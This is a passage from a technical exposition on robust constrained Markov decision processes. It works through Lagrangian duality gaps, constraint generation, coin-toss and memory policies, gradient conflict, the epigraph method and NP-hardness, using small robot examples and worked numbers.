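If the set of costs and budgets is closed and bounded, this condition guarantees finite prices that close the gap. It also limits how high they can be. Let V* be the best reward under the constraints. At the right prices no policy has a Lagrangian above V*, and that of d̂ is at least r·d̂ + ζ Σ_h λ_h. So

Σ_h λ_h ≤ (V* − r·d̂) / ζ

In the example with two shortcuts, always taking the public road gives zero reward and leaves 0.4 of the budget unused under both hypotheses. The limit is 0.64/0.4 = 1.6, which equals the sum of the two Lagrange multipliers.

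Without strict feasibility, the Lagrange multipliers can grow without limit. Suppose crossing a lawn earns 1, and for every t from 0 to 1 there is a hypothesis under which crossing uses t of a budget of t². The robot may cross with probability at most t for every positive t, so it can never cross. To deter it with one of these hypotheses, the designer needs a multiplier of 1/t, which makes the robot's total t. A smaller t brings the total closer to the correct value of 0, but no finite multiplier reaches it.

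Prohibitions are never strictly feasible, because their budget is zero and a cost can't be negative. Duality still holds when the list of constraints is finite. For the robot with four routes, multipliers of 9, 7 and 4 on the prohibitions on A, B and C reduce the value of each of those routes to 1, the same as route D. Any higher multipliers also work.

### Adding hypotheses only when the plan breaks them

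A computer can't list infinitely many constraints, but solving the problem rarely requires most of them. Constraint generation starts with a few constraints, or none, and finds the best policy under them. It then searches the full set for the constraint that this policy violates most, adds it to the program and solves again. Once the policy violates no constraint in the full set, it is optimal for that set.

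With the two shortcuts, the planner first computes a plan without either hypothesis. This plan always crosses the lawn, for a reward of 1, but it breaks h1, so the planner adds h1. The new plan crosses the lawn 40% of the time and uses the private road 60% of the time, for a reward of 0.76. This plan breaks h2, and adding h2 gives the final plan, with a reward of 0.64. The planner leaves out some constraints until the end, so each earlier reward is an upper bound on the final one.

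The search step is easy for an ellipsoid, because the planner can calculate the worst cost vector directly. For an irregular set, finding that vector can be the hardest part of the procedure.

If the occupancy measure has n free dimensions, at most n hypotheses in the credible set need a positive Lagrange multiplier, even if the set is infinite. For example, ten states with two actions each leave ten free dimensions, so at most ten hypotheses need a positive multiplier.

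With an infinite set, the planner may keep finding smaller and smaller violations. It can stop when the worst one is below some tolerance ε, then repair the plan by mixing the current occupancy measure with the strictly feasible d̂. Giving d̂ a weight of ε/(ε + ζ) makes the mixture satisfy every constraint exactly. With ζ = 0.4 and ε = 0.01, that weight is only 2.4%.

### Worst-case values under uncertain dynamics

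Now suppose the designer also doesn't know where the robot's actions lead, only that the transition probabilities P lie in some uncertainty set 𝒫. The worst-case value of a policy π is its lowest expected discounted reward over that set:

V_r(π) = min over P in 𝒫 of the expected value of Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t)

For a cost, the worst case is the highest expected total instead.

Most methods assume that the uncertainty is rectangular. In the strictest version, the worst transition probabilities at each state-action pair can be chosen independently of those at every other pair. For example, the robot can't use ice at one junction to predict ice at the next. A looser version lets the probabilities for different actions in the same state depend on each other, but keeps the states independent. Uncertainty about a storm that would ice every road at once is not rectangular. A planner that treats it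 as rectangular will guard against combinations of icy and dry roads that can't occur.

Rectangularity lets the planner compute a policy's worst-case value one state at a time. In the strict version, the value u(s) from state s satisfies

u(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) [r(s, a) + γ min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ_s′ p(s′) u(s′)]

where 𝒫(s, a) is the set of possible transition probabilities for action a in state s. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, prove that these two kinds of rectangular set are the only ones for which such a calculation works in full generality. In the strict version, a problem without constraints also has an optimal policy that never randomises and depends only on the current state.

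When the dynamics are uncertain, those that are worst for the reward may not be the worst for a constraint. A policy then has a different occupancy measure for each, so a designer who covers ten constraint hypotheses may need eleven measures, one for the reward and one for each constraint. When the dynamics are known, the reward and the constraints, weighted by their Lagrange multipliers, add up to the value of one combined reward. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* points out that this no longer holds when the worst-case dynamics differ.

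The same paper identifies another problem, which arises even with a single reward. If every policy is paired with its own worst dynamics, the average of two policies' occupancy measures may not be the occupancy measure of any policy. In the example that proves this, the environment sometimes moves the agent to whichever state is worst for its policy. Two policies have different worst states, so the average of their occupancy measures splits these moves between both states. But a policy that randomises between their actions usually has only one worst state, which receives all the moves.

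The usual proof of strong duality needs such averages, so it fails here, but there may still be no duality gap. For instance, there is none if the same dynamics are worst for the reward and for every constraint, whatever the policy. The designer can then plan for those dynamics as if they were known.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* uses "strong duality" in a different sense, to mean that it makes no difference whether the policy or the worst dynamics are chosen first. Its result is for problems without constraints, so it doesn't rule out a Lagrangian duality gap in constrained problems.

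### A two-state counterexample

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* gives an example with a duality gap. Its two states could represent a robot that is either working or charging. The robot receives a reward of 1 for each time step it spends working. At each of these steps, it can keep working or try to charge. The charger is available with an unknown probability f between 0.25 and 0.75. If it is available, the robot spends the next step charging and then goes back to work. The constraint requires the robot's discounted charging time to reach a threshold for every f in that range.

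Let x be the probability that the robot tries to charge at a working step, and set γ to 0.5. Let W be its discounted working time and K its discounted charging time. The robot is always doing one or the other, so W + K = 1/(1 − γ) = 2. Each successful attempt leads to one step of charging a step later, so K = ½xfW. Solving these two equations gives

W = 4 / (2 + xf) and K = 2xf / (2 + xf)

The reward is lowest when the charger is usually free, because the robot then loses the most working time. The charging time is lowest when the charger is usually busy. Substituting f = 0.75 into W and f = 0.25 into K gives the two worst cases:

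V_r = 16 / (8 + 3x) and V_g = 2x / (8 + x)

The paper's example of a duality gap uses a threshold of 1, which no policy can meet, and reports a gap of 21/22. A robot that tries to charge at every opportunity guarantees a charging time of only 2/9, and would reach only 2/3 even if the charger were always free. The paper's formula for the required x gives 8, which can't be a probability. The reported gap is also positive, but the paper subtracts the dual value from the constrained value, and that difference can never be positive.

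The formulas do give a gap at a threshold the robot can meet. Take 1/9. The constraint 2x/(8 + x) ≥ 1/9 requires x to be at least 8/17. The reward falls as x rises, so the best choice is exactly 8/17, and the guaranteed reward is

16 / (8 + 24/17) = 272/160 = 1.7

For the dual, let λ be the payment for each unit of guaranteed charging time above the threshold. The Lagrangian is

L(x, λ) = 16/(8 + 3x) + λ[2x/(8 + x) − 1/9]

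Its slope in x is positive when (8 + 3x)/(8 + x) is greater than √(3/λ). That fraction grows with x, so as x increases, L can switch from falling to rising but never from rising to falling. Its maximum is therefore at x = 0 or x = 1, where it equals 2 − λ/9 and 16/11 + λ/9 respectively. The larger of these two is smallest when they are equal, at λ = 27/11. The dual value is then 2 − 3/11 = 19/11, or about 1.727, and the gap is

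19/11 − 17/10 = 3/110

or about 0.027. Lack of strict feasibility isn't the cause, since a robot that always tries to charge guarantees twice the required time. The table repeats the calculation for other thresholds.

| Charging threshold | Best guaranteed reward | Dual value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.000 | 2.000 | 0 |
| 1/18 | 1.842 | 1.864 | 0.022 |
| 1/9 | 1.700 | 1.727 | 0.027 |
| 1/6 | 1.571 | 1.591 | 0.019 |
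| 2/9 | 1.455 | 1.455 | 0 |

The Lagrange multipliers fail here in a way they didn't with the two shortcuts, where the correct policy was among those that maximised the Lagrangian. No reward for charging makes x = 8/17 the robot's best choice. If the reward is below 27/11, the robot never charges, and if it is above 27/11, the robot tries to charge all the time. At 27/11, the robot is indifferent between the two and prefers both to the correct policy.

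The gap is 1.6% of the guaranteed reward. In two-state problems of this form, it never exceeds 8.6% of the reward the robot could get without the constraint, whatever the discount factor, the range of f or the threshold. Problems with more states could have larger gaps. The paper also notes that a positive gap doesn't by itself prevent algorithms that adjust Lagrange multipliers from converging to the best policy.

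Hard prohibitions have no duality gap if the uncertainty is rectangular in the strict sense, the problem is finite and some policy is sure to obey them. Suppose a policy has a small chance of taking an action that could lead to a forbidden state. The reward it can gain from doing so is at most proportional to that chance. Its worst-case probability of breaking the prohibition is at least proportional to the same chance, because rectangularity allows the bad outcome to occur at that step. With a large enough Lagrange multiplier, the penalty for any such risk outweighs the gain, so the gap is zero. The charging robot has a gap because its constraint is a threshold that it can meet by charging some of the time.

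### Tossing a coin once

The charging robot can close its duality gap by tossing a fair coin once before it starts. On heads it tries to charge at every opportunity, and on tails it never does. Its guaranteed charging time is the average of 2/9 and 0, which is 1/9, so it meets the threshold. Its guaranteed reward is the average of 16/11 and 2, which is 19/11, equal to the dual value.

A robot that tosses a new coin at every step does worse. With x = 1/2, it guarantees slightly more charging than it needs, 0.118, but a reward of only 1.684. Adjusting x can raise the reward only to the 1.7 found above.

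If f were known, a single toss would have no advantage, because some value of x would give the same working and charging times as the toss. That value is 8/17 if f is 0.25 and 8/19 if f is 0.75. A robot that doesn't know f must use 8/17 to be sure of charging enough. If the charger turns out to be usually free, the robot charges more than it needs to and loses working time. A robot that tosses a coin at the start gets the same times as x = 8/17 when f is 0.25 and the same times as x = 8/19 when f is 0.75, without knowing f.

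Each policy can be plotted as a point on a graph, with its guaranteed charging time on the horizontal axis and its guaranteed reward on the vertical axis. As x goes from 0 to 1, the points trace a curve from (0, 2) to (2/9, 16/11) that lies below the straight line between its ends. The coin toss puts the robot on that line. The dual value is always the height of the line, because with a fixed multiplier the robot chooses whichever point is furthest in one direction, and a point below the line is never the furthest. Allowing mixtures therefore leaves the dual value unchanged and raises the constrained value to equal it.

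### Strong duality over a different set of policies

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*, prove a general version of this result. In their setting, the agent draws one deterministic policy at random at the start of each episode and follows it until the end. They define the worst-case value of such a mixture as the average of its members' worst-case values:

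V_r(mixture) = Σ_i α_i V_r(π_i)

where α_i is the probability of drawing policy π_i. This makes the reward and every constraint linear in the probabilities α_i, so strong duality follows if some mixture is strictly feasible.

This doesn't contradict the counterexample, which allows only policies that use the same probabilities every time they visit a state. The paper that gives the counterexample objects that Zhang and colleagues obtain strong duality by redefining the problem. They do, but this is harmless for the charging robot. It tosses a coin to choose between two deterministic policies, which gives it a real guarantee of 19/11.

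In other cases the definition can be far too pessimistic. Suppose a dispatcher sends a robot to a north or a south depot, with unknown probabilities. At the north depot, the robot can either make a delivery, which earns 1, or charge, which adds 1 unit of charge. At the south depot, it always does some of both, earning 0.5 and adding 0.5 units of charge. The robot must guarantee an expected charge of at least 0.4.

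A robot that charges with probability 0.4 whenever it reaches the north depot guarantees a charge of 0.4 and a reward of 0.5. Of the two deterministic policies, always charging there guarantees a charge of 0.5 but no reward, and always delivering there guarantees a reward of 0.5 but no charge. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, a mixture of these two policies needs a weight of 0.8 on always charging to reach a charge of 0.4, so its value is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The dual value is also 0.1, so the duality gap is zero, but the robot that randomises at the depot guarantees five times as much reward.

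The definition is so harsh here because it lets the dispatcher choose a depot after seeing which policy the robot has drawn. If the dispatcher can't see it, drawing "always charge" with probability 0.4 gives the same guarantees as randomising on arrival. The average of the worst cases is never higher than the worst case of the average, so the definition gives a valid but possibly weak guarantee. For the charging robot the two values are equal, because one of its two policies never uses the charger and so isn't affected by f.

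A designer can keep the better policy available by letting the robot draw from randomised policies as well as deterministic ones. The same proof of strong duality applies, and the mixtures then include every policy that randomises at the depot.

### Other uses of memory

A robot that tosses a coin once has to remember the result, and other kinds of memory can help more. Ganguly and Ghosh (2025), in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP*, show that policies based only on the current state can be suboptimal in robust constrained MDPs, even with rectangular uncertainty. In an example like theirs, a robot has no control over whether it spends the morning delivering, for a reward of 1, or charging, for 1 unit of charge. Each has a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. In the afternoon the robot chooses between them, and it must guarantee an expected charge of 1 for the day.

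If it remembers the morning, it does the other task in the afternoon and always gets a reward of 1 and a charge of 1. No policy can guarantee more, because reward and charge add up to 2 every day. If it can't remember, it has to charge with probability 0.6 in the afternoon, in case the chance of charging in the morning was only 0.4. Its guaranteed reward is then 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8.

Tossing a coin at the start of the day wouldn't help the forgetful robot, because the toss only changes the probability of charging in the afternoon. Both worst-case values are linear in that probability, so there is no duality gap and the dual value is also 0.8. A zero gap therefore shows only that Lagrange multipliers can be used to find the best policy in the class the designer allowed, and a policy outside that class may be much better.

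The charging robot can also beat its dual value of 19/11. Suppose it tosses a biased coin at the start. With probability 5/9, it tries to charge until it succeeds once and then never tries again. Otherwise, it never tries at all. Trying until the first success gives a discounted charging time of 1/5 if the charger is usually busy and 3/7 if it is usually free. With the coin toss, the guaranteed charging time is 5/9 × 1/5 = 1/9, as required. The guaranteed reward is 2 − 5/9 × 3/7 = 37/21, or about 1.762, compared with 1.727 for the fair coin and 1.7 for the best policy without memory. Stopping after the first success prevents the robot from charging too much when the charger is usually free.

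Memory makes planning harder because the robot's past becomes part of its state. Ganguly and Ghosh keep the state smaller by recording only how much of the requirement remains, instead of the whole history. Planning can be difficult even without memory. In *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) prove that finding even a nearly optimal policy can be NP-hard for a class of problems that includes robust constrained MDPs.

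## What can be computed when the dynamics are uncertain

Neither of the standard exact methods works when the dynamics are uncertain. The linear program needs a single occupancy measure, and dynamic programming (the state-by-state calculation of values) needs a single total, but a robot with several worst-case costs has neither. Researchers have therefore mainly used policy gradient methods, which calculate how slight changes in a policy's action probabilities would affect the total, take a small step in the best direction and repeat.

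In an ordinary MDP where the robot might start in any state, a policy that no small change can improve is optimal. When the dynamics are uncertain, such a policy can still be far from optimal.

### Gradient conflict

This example adapts one that Kitamura and colleagues published in 2026. A robot waits in a north bay or a south bay, one of which has a charger. The designer doesn't know which, and the robot's policy can depend only on the bay it is in. At each step the robot either charges or idles. If it charges, it follows a beacon to the charger, or stays there if it has already arrived. If it idles next to the charger, a truck tows it to the other bay and the robot pays a fine of 1 on the next step. It pays nothing for charging or for idling in the bay without the charger. The robot is equally likely to start in either bay, and γ is 0.9.

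The designer wants to minimise fines in the north bay and allows none in the south bay. If the robot always charges, it never pays a fine, so this policy is optimal. With a multiplier of 1, the Lagrangian is the worst-case north fines plus the worst-case south fines. Its lowest value is 0, the same as the constrained optimum, so there is no duality gap.

Now suppose the robot begins by always idling. The worst-case fines are 0.45 for each bay, or 0.9 in total. If the robot then charges 10% of the time in the north bay, the worst-case north fines fall to 0.445, because charging sometimes delays the tow. But the worst-case south fines rise to 1.076, because if the charger is in the south, the robot keeps leaving a bay where it could idle without being fined, and then idles next to the charger.

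Charging occasionally in the south bay has the opposite effect, and charging 10% of the time in both bays raises both worst cases to 1.06. No small change lowers the total, so a gradient method that starts at this point will not leave it. The same is true for any multiplier between about 0.01 and 160.

Kitamura and colleagues (2024) call this a gradient conflict and prove that it can happen for every discount factor, even with two possible transition models. In their construction, the policy where the method stops has a Lagrangian at least 3γ/(16(1 − γ)) above the minimum. For γ = 0.9, this bound is about 1.69, compared with a highest possible total of 10 for a single cost. For a suitable budget, the multiplier in their construction also solves the dual problem, so finding the right multiplier doesn't prevent the conflict.

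### The epigraph method

The same 2024 paper proposes a method that avoids adding gradients together. It minimises a cost J₀ subject to budgets b₁ to b_N on other costs J₁ to J_N, where each J is a worst case over the dynamics. The designer picks a target b₀ for the main cost and looks for the policy that minimises the largest excess:

Δ(π) = max {J₀(π) − b₀, J₁(π) − b₁, …, J_N(π) − b_N}

If the smallest possible Δ is zero or less, some policy meets the target and all the budgets, so the designer can try a lower target; otherwise the target is too low. Repeatedly halving the range of possible targets soon locates the best one. Researchers call this the epigraph form of the problem.

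The method doesn't need strong duality. It works, for example, on the charging robot with a duality gap, whose best guaranteed reward was 1.7 and for which no multiplier gave the right policy. Because this robot maximises reward, Δ is now the larger of its shortfalls in reward and in charging time. The reward lies between 0 and 2, so the search first tries a target of 1 and then 1.5, and the robot can reach both. It can't reach 1.75, because even the best policy misses either the reward target or the charging threshold by 0.014. The search then tries 1.625 and converges to 1.7 and the correct policy.

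To minimise Δ for a given target, the algorithm finds the cost with the largest excess and takes a gradient step on that cost alone. Kitamura and colleagues claimed that this inner search cannot get stuck at a policy that fails to minimise Δ. They concluded that the full method finds a policy within ε of the best after a number of policy evaluations that grows roughly as 1/ε⁴, which would have been the first such guarantee for robust constrained MDPs.

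In tests on randomly generated problems with five constraints, averaged over 10 random seeds, the epigraph method quickly found policies that met the constraints with low objective values. It did so whether the dynamics were known, came from a list of five models, or came from a rectangular set around a nominal model. A Lagrangian method failed to find a feasible policy in the rectangular setting, and averaging the policies it had produced failed with the list of five models.

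### The withdrawn guarantee

An erratum to the paper withdraws the guarantee because the proof that the inner search succeeds is wrong. The reformulation and the search over targets are still correct.

The mistake concerns ties, where two excesses are equally large. Testing whether a policy is a stopping point then requires considering every weighted average of the two gradients, but the proof treated this as equivalent to considering each gradient separately. The erratum gives an example with slopes of −1 and 1. Neither is zero, so each one alone implies that a step would help, but their average is zero, so the policy is a stopping point.

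The parking robot has such a tie. Suppose the target for north fines is 0, which the robot can meet by always charging. If it always idles, the excess is 0.45 for each bay. A step that lowers the north fines raises the south fines by far more, so the south fines become the largest excess and the next step reverses the change. The algorithm therefore stays close to idling and wrongly classifies a target of 0 as unachievable.

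In the 2026 paper's version of the example, the robot has a 10% chance of starting under tow, and all fines count towards a single cost. The worst-case cost is 0.505 for always idling and 0.1 for always charging, yet idling is a strict local minimum. Kitamura and colleagues prove that, for a small enough step size, gradient steps starting from idling never move any action probability by more than three times the step size. This version has no constraints, so the result also refutes earlier guarantees for unconstrained robust MDPs.

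A designer could get past this trap by starting from several different policies. That helps with individual problems, but the same paper shows that, under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, no method can be both fast and reliable on all of them.

### Why many costs and uncertain dynamics are hard together

The proof of hardness encodes a logic puzzle as a planning problem. Suppose a robot looks after a building with many doors. Each tenant names three doors and says whether each should be open or shut. When a tenant calls, the robot goes to one of that tenant's doors and opens or shuts it, and the tenant is satisfied if this matches what they wanted for that door.

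The robot's policy depends only on its location, so it must follow the same rule at a given door no matter which tenant called. If one tenant wants door A open and another wants it shut, the robot has to satisfy one of them at a different door. Finding rules that satisfy every tenant is 3-SAT, which is NP-hard. With 30 doors there are about a billion possible sets of rules. Randomising at the doors doesn't avoid this difficulty, because a good enough randomised policy can be rounded to a set of rules that works.

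The problem is hard even with a single cost function if the uncertain dynamics determine who calls and the set of models is just a list with one model per tenant. For γ = 0.9, it is NP-hard even to find a policy whose worst-case cost is within 3.6 of the lowest achievable, on a scale from 0 to 10.

With rectangular dynamics and a single cost, the problem is easy to solve by dynamic programming. Kitamura and colleagues make it hard again by giving each tenant a separate cost function. Under tenant m's cost function, the total cost from the moment of a call is at least 9.09 if tenant m calls and at most 9 if anyone else does, so the worst case is always a call from tenant m. Each constraint therefore tests the robot's rules on a different tenant, and a feasible policy needs rules that satisfy every tenant. If such rules exist, the robot can keep every worst-case cost to 8.18; otherwise, at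 least one will be 8.55 or more, whatever the robot does. Just deciding whether any policy satisfies the constraints is therefore NP-hard.

Covering a large credible set under uncertain dynamics is a problem of this form, with one cost function per constraint hypothesis. The proof uses one cost function per tenant, so it doesn't show that problems with two or three hypotheses are hard. It also assumes that the robot can't remember who called. A robot that could remember would be able to satisfy each tenant separately, so the proof doesn't establish how hard it is to plan with memory.

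Uncertain costs don't cause the same trouble when the dynamics are known. Suppose one policy has a largest cost of 8 under the various hypotheses and another has a largest cost of 5. If we mix their occupancy measures with weights of 0.99 and 0.01, the mixture's cost under every hypothesis is at most 0.99 × 8 + 0.01 × 5 = 7.97. With known dynamics, the mixture is the occupancy measure of a policy, and if the first policy visits every state, the new policy is a small step from the first. A small step can therefore improve any policy that isn't the best.

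This argument fails for the parking robot because no single small step reproduces the mixture for both possible charger locations. The step is to charge more often in the north bay if the charger is in the north, and in the south bay if it is in the south.

| Cost functions | Dynamics | Finding a nearly optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Many | Known | Easy, by linear programming |
| One | Rectangular set | Easy, by dynamic programming |
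| One | Arbitrary list of models | NP-hard in general |
| Many | Rectangular set | NP-hard in general, as is deciding feasibility |

Kitamura and colleagues also prove that gradient steps do succeed if each policy has only one worst-case transition model, as it does when the dynamics are known and the costs are uncertain. But their bound on the number of steps contains the factor (1 − γ)⁻¹⁸, which is 10¹⁸ for γ = 0.9, so the linear program is still the better choice when the dynamics are known.

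### Rectified Robust Policy Optimization

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* offers a different algorithm, which also works without multipliers. It maximises a worst-case reward subject to thresholds on other worst-case values, and it records the reward of the latest policy that passed its checks. At each iteration it evaluates the current policy and does one of three things:

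- If every constraint holds and the reward is at least as high as the record, all within a tolerance δ, it saves the policy and sets the record to that policy's reward.
- If a constraint falls short by more than δ, it takes a step to improve that constraint's worst-case value.
- If the constraints hold but the reward is more than δ below the record, it takes a step to improve the reward.

As printed, the algorithm leaves the policy unchanged when it updates the record. If the evaluations are exact, the next iteration evaluates the same policy, gets the same values and updates the record again, so the search stalls at the first policy that passes. An implementation would need to add a reward step or set the record slightly above what the policy achieved.

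Let c be the largest difference, in total variation, between two models' predictions for the same state and action. After T iterations, the expected shortfall in reward is at most a term that shrinks as 1/√T plus a term proportional to c, which does not shrink as T grows. The tolerance for violating the constraints contains a similar term. The paper as first submitted gave a stronger guarantee that left out c, because the proof mishandled a quantity that can be negative. The error was found during public review.

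This corrected guarantee is compatible with the hardness results because it is very weak on the hard problems. In the building with many doors, two models can differ completely on who calls, so c is 1, its highest possible value. The term added by the correction can be large even for small uncertainty sets. In the proof, it is 2/(1 − γ)² times the difference between the distributions of states that a policy visits under two worst-case models. For γ = 0.99, the discount factor in the experiments, the multiplier is 20,000, and no total reward can exceed 100. The bound is therefore informative only if the two distributions differ by less than 0.005. The researchers also accept that an algorithm that ignores the uncertainty should have a bound of the same form.

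The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. In a 4 × 6 gridworld, the agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the target, −1 for hitting an obstacle and −0.1 for any other move. Its expected discounted number of collisions with obstacles or walls had to stay below 0.2. Moves always worked in training but could slip during testing. The robust algorithm learned the longer, safer path, while CRPO, an earlier method that does not account for uncertainty, took the shortest one.

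In Mountain Car, where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, the agent incurred a cost of 1 for each step at a speed above 0.06. The worst case raised gravity by 20%, from 0.0025 to 0.003. Both algorithms learned to reach the goal under normal gravity, but the robust one incurred much less cost under the stronger gravity.

These two comparisons show the benefit of planning for uncertainty, but not how close the policy came to the best one. A test on a simulated running robot with an energy limit compared the new algorithm with stronger methods. A robust policy gradient method without constraints scored highest but broke the limit. The new algorithm stayed within the limit and did better than a robust Lagrangian method.

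### A version without the search over targets

Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, remove the search over targets from the epigraph method. One reason is speed, since each new target requires another full inner search. Another is that when the evaluations are noisy, a single wrong comparison can send the search into the wrong half of the range. They instead minimise

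max {J₀(π) / λ, J₁(π) − b₁, …, J_N(π) − b_N}

where λ is a large fixed number. If a policy breaks a budget by a noticeable amount, that excess is the largest term and the algorithm reduces it. Otherwise the algorithm reduces the main cost.

For γ = 0.9 and λ = 200, the first term is at most 10/200 = 0.05, so the best feasible policy's maximum is also at most 0.05. The minimiser's maximum is no larger, so it exceeds no budget by more than 0.05. Its main cost is also no higher than the best feasible policy's.

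On each of four test problems, the method was about two to four times as fast as the epigraph method at γ = 0.9. It took between 49 and 177 seconds, compared with 191 to 454 seconds for the epigraph method.

It is harder to establish whether the algorithm finds the minimiser. Ganguly and colleagues claim that it reaches a feasible policy within ε of the best after a number of iterations proportional to 1/ε², if the optimal policy stays below every budget by a known margin ξ. This condition is demanding because the best policy often uses its whole budget, as it did in the examples of the two shortcuts and the charging robot. Without a known margin, they claim a number of iterations proportional to 1/ε⁴ and allow constraint violations of up to ε.

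The condition doesn't exclude the hard problems. In the building with many doors, suppose the designer sets every budget at 8.37, halfway between 8.18 and 8.55. If some set of rules satisfies every tenant, a policy exists with a margin of 0.18. Otherwise, no policy is feasible. An algorithm guaranteed to find a feasible policy in a modest number of steps, each requiring little computation, would therefore solve 3-SAT.

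Their focus on sets of models within a certain Kullback–Leibler divergence of a nominal one doesn't resolve the difficulty either. If the nominal model makes each of M tenants equally likely to call, a set of radius ln M includes every distribution of calls, and transitions that are certain in the nominal model stay the same. So the claim can't hold for all these problems unless P = NP or the constants in the bound grow faster than any polynomial in the problem's size. The 2026 paper doesn't discuss this algorithm, although Arnob Ghosh is an author of both papers.

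The algorithm could fail on the parking robot problem. If north fines and south fines are both constraints with a budget of zero, always idling is a local minimum of the maximum above. Ganguly and colleagues' gradient step differs from the epigraph method's, but any method that takes small downhill steps can get stuck at a local minimum if it starts near one.

### Checking a policy and bounding what it misses

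A designer can check the policy that the search returns without having to trust the search. If the uncertainty in the dynamics is rectangular, dynamic programming can compute the policy's worst-case cost under each hypothesis. If the dynamics come from a list of models, the designer can evaluate the policy under each model. Kitamura and colleagues estimate that this takes, for one cost function, roughly the number of states squared, times the number of actions, times the number of models. With 100 states, four actions, 20 models and 1,000 constraint hypotheses, that is about 800 million operations, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds.

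A policy that passes the check satisfies every hypothesized constraint under every model in the set, whichever algorithm produced the policy. But the check isn't always practical, because even approximating one policy's worst-case cost is NP-hard for sets of models with no special structure.

Finding out how much reward the policy gives up is harder, but the designer can bound it by solving the linear program for any one model in the set. A policy that satisfies the constraints under every model satisfies them under this one, and its guaranteed reward can't exceed what it earns here. The linear program's answer is therefore an upper limit on the best guaranteed reward. For the charging robot with a threshold of 1/9, the limit is 1.889, so a designer with a policy that guarantees 1.7 knows that the best policy guarantees at most 0.189 more. The limit also applies to policies with memory, and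 the best one found so far guarantees 1.762.

If the linear program has no solution for one of the models, no policy can satisfy the constraints under every model in the set. A failed gradient search does not prove that no such policy exists, as the parking robot example shows.

Hard prohibitions are much easier to handle than budgets when the dynamics are rectangular. The designer first removes every action that any hypothesis forbids, then removes any action that could lead, under some model, to a state with no actions left, and repeats this second step until nothing changes. If the starting state still has an action, dynamic programming finds the policy with the best worst-case reward among the remaining actions. This works for any number of prohibitions. The difficult problems all involve budgets above zero, which let the robot incur some cost under every hypothesis as long as it stays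 within each hypothesis's budget.

When the constraints are budgets, a designer can sometimes find a feasible policy by being more cautious than necessary. After rescaling the costs so that all the budgets are equal, the designer gives each state-action pair the highest cost that any hypothesis assigns to it. Dynamic programming can then find the policy with the lowest worst-case total, and if that total is within the budget, the policy satisfies every hypothesis. The extra caution can substantially reduce the reward. In the example with two shortcuts, the combined cost would limit the robot to 0.4 shortcuts per trip in total, instead of 0.4 of each kind, and its best reward would fall from 0.64 to 0.4.
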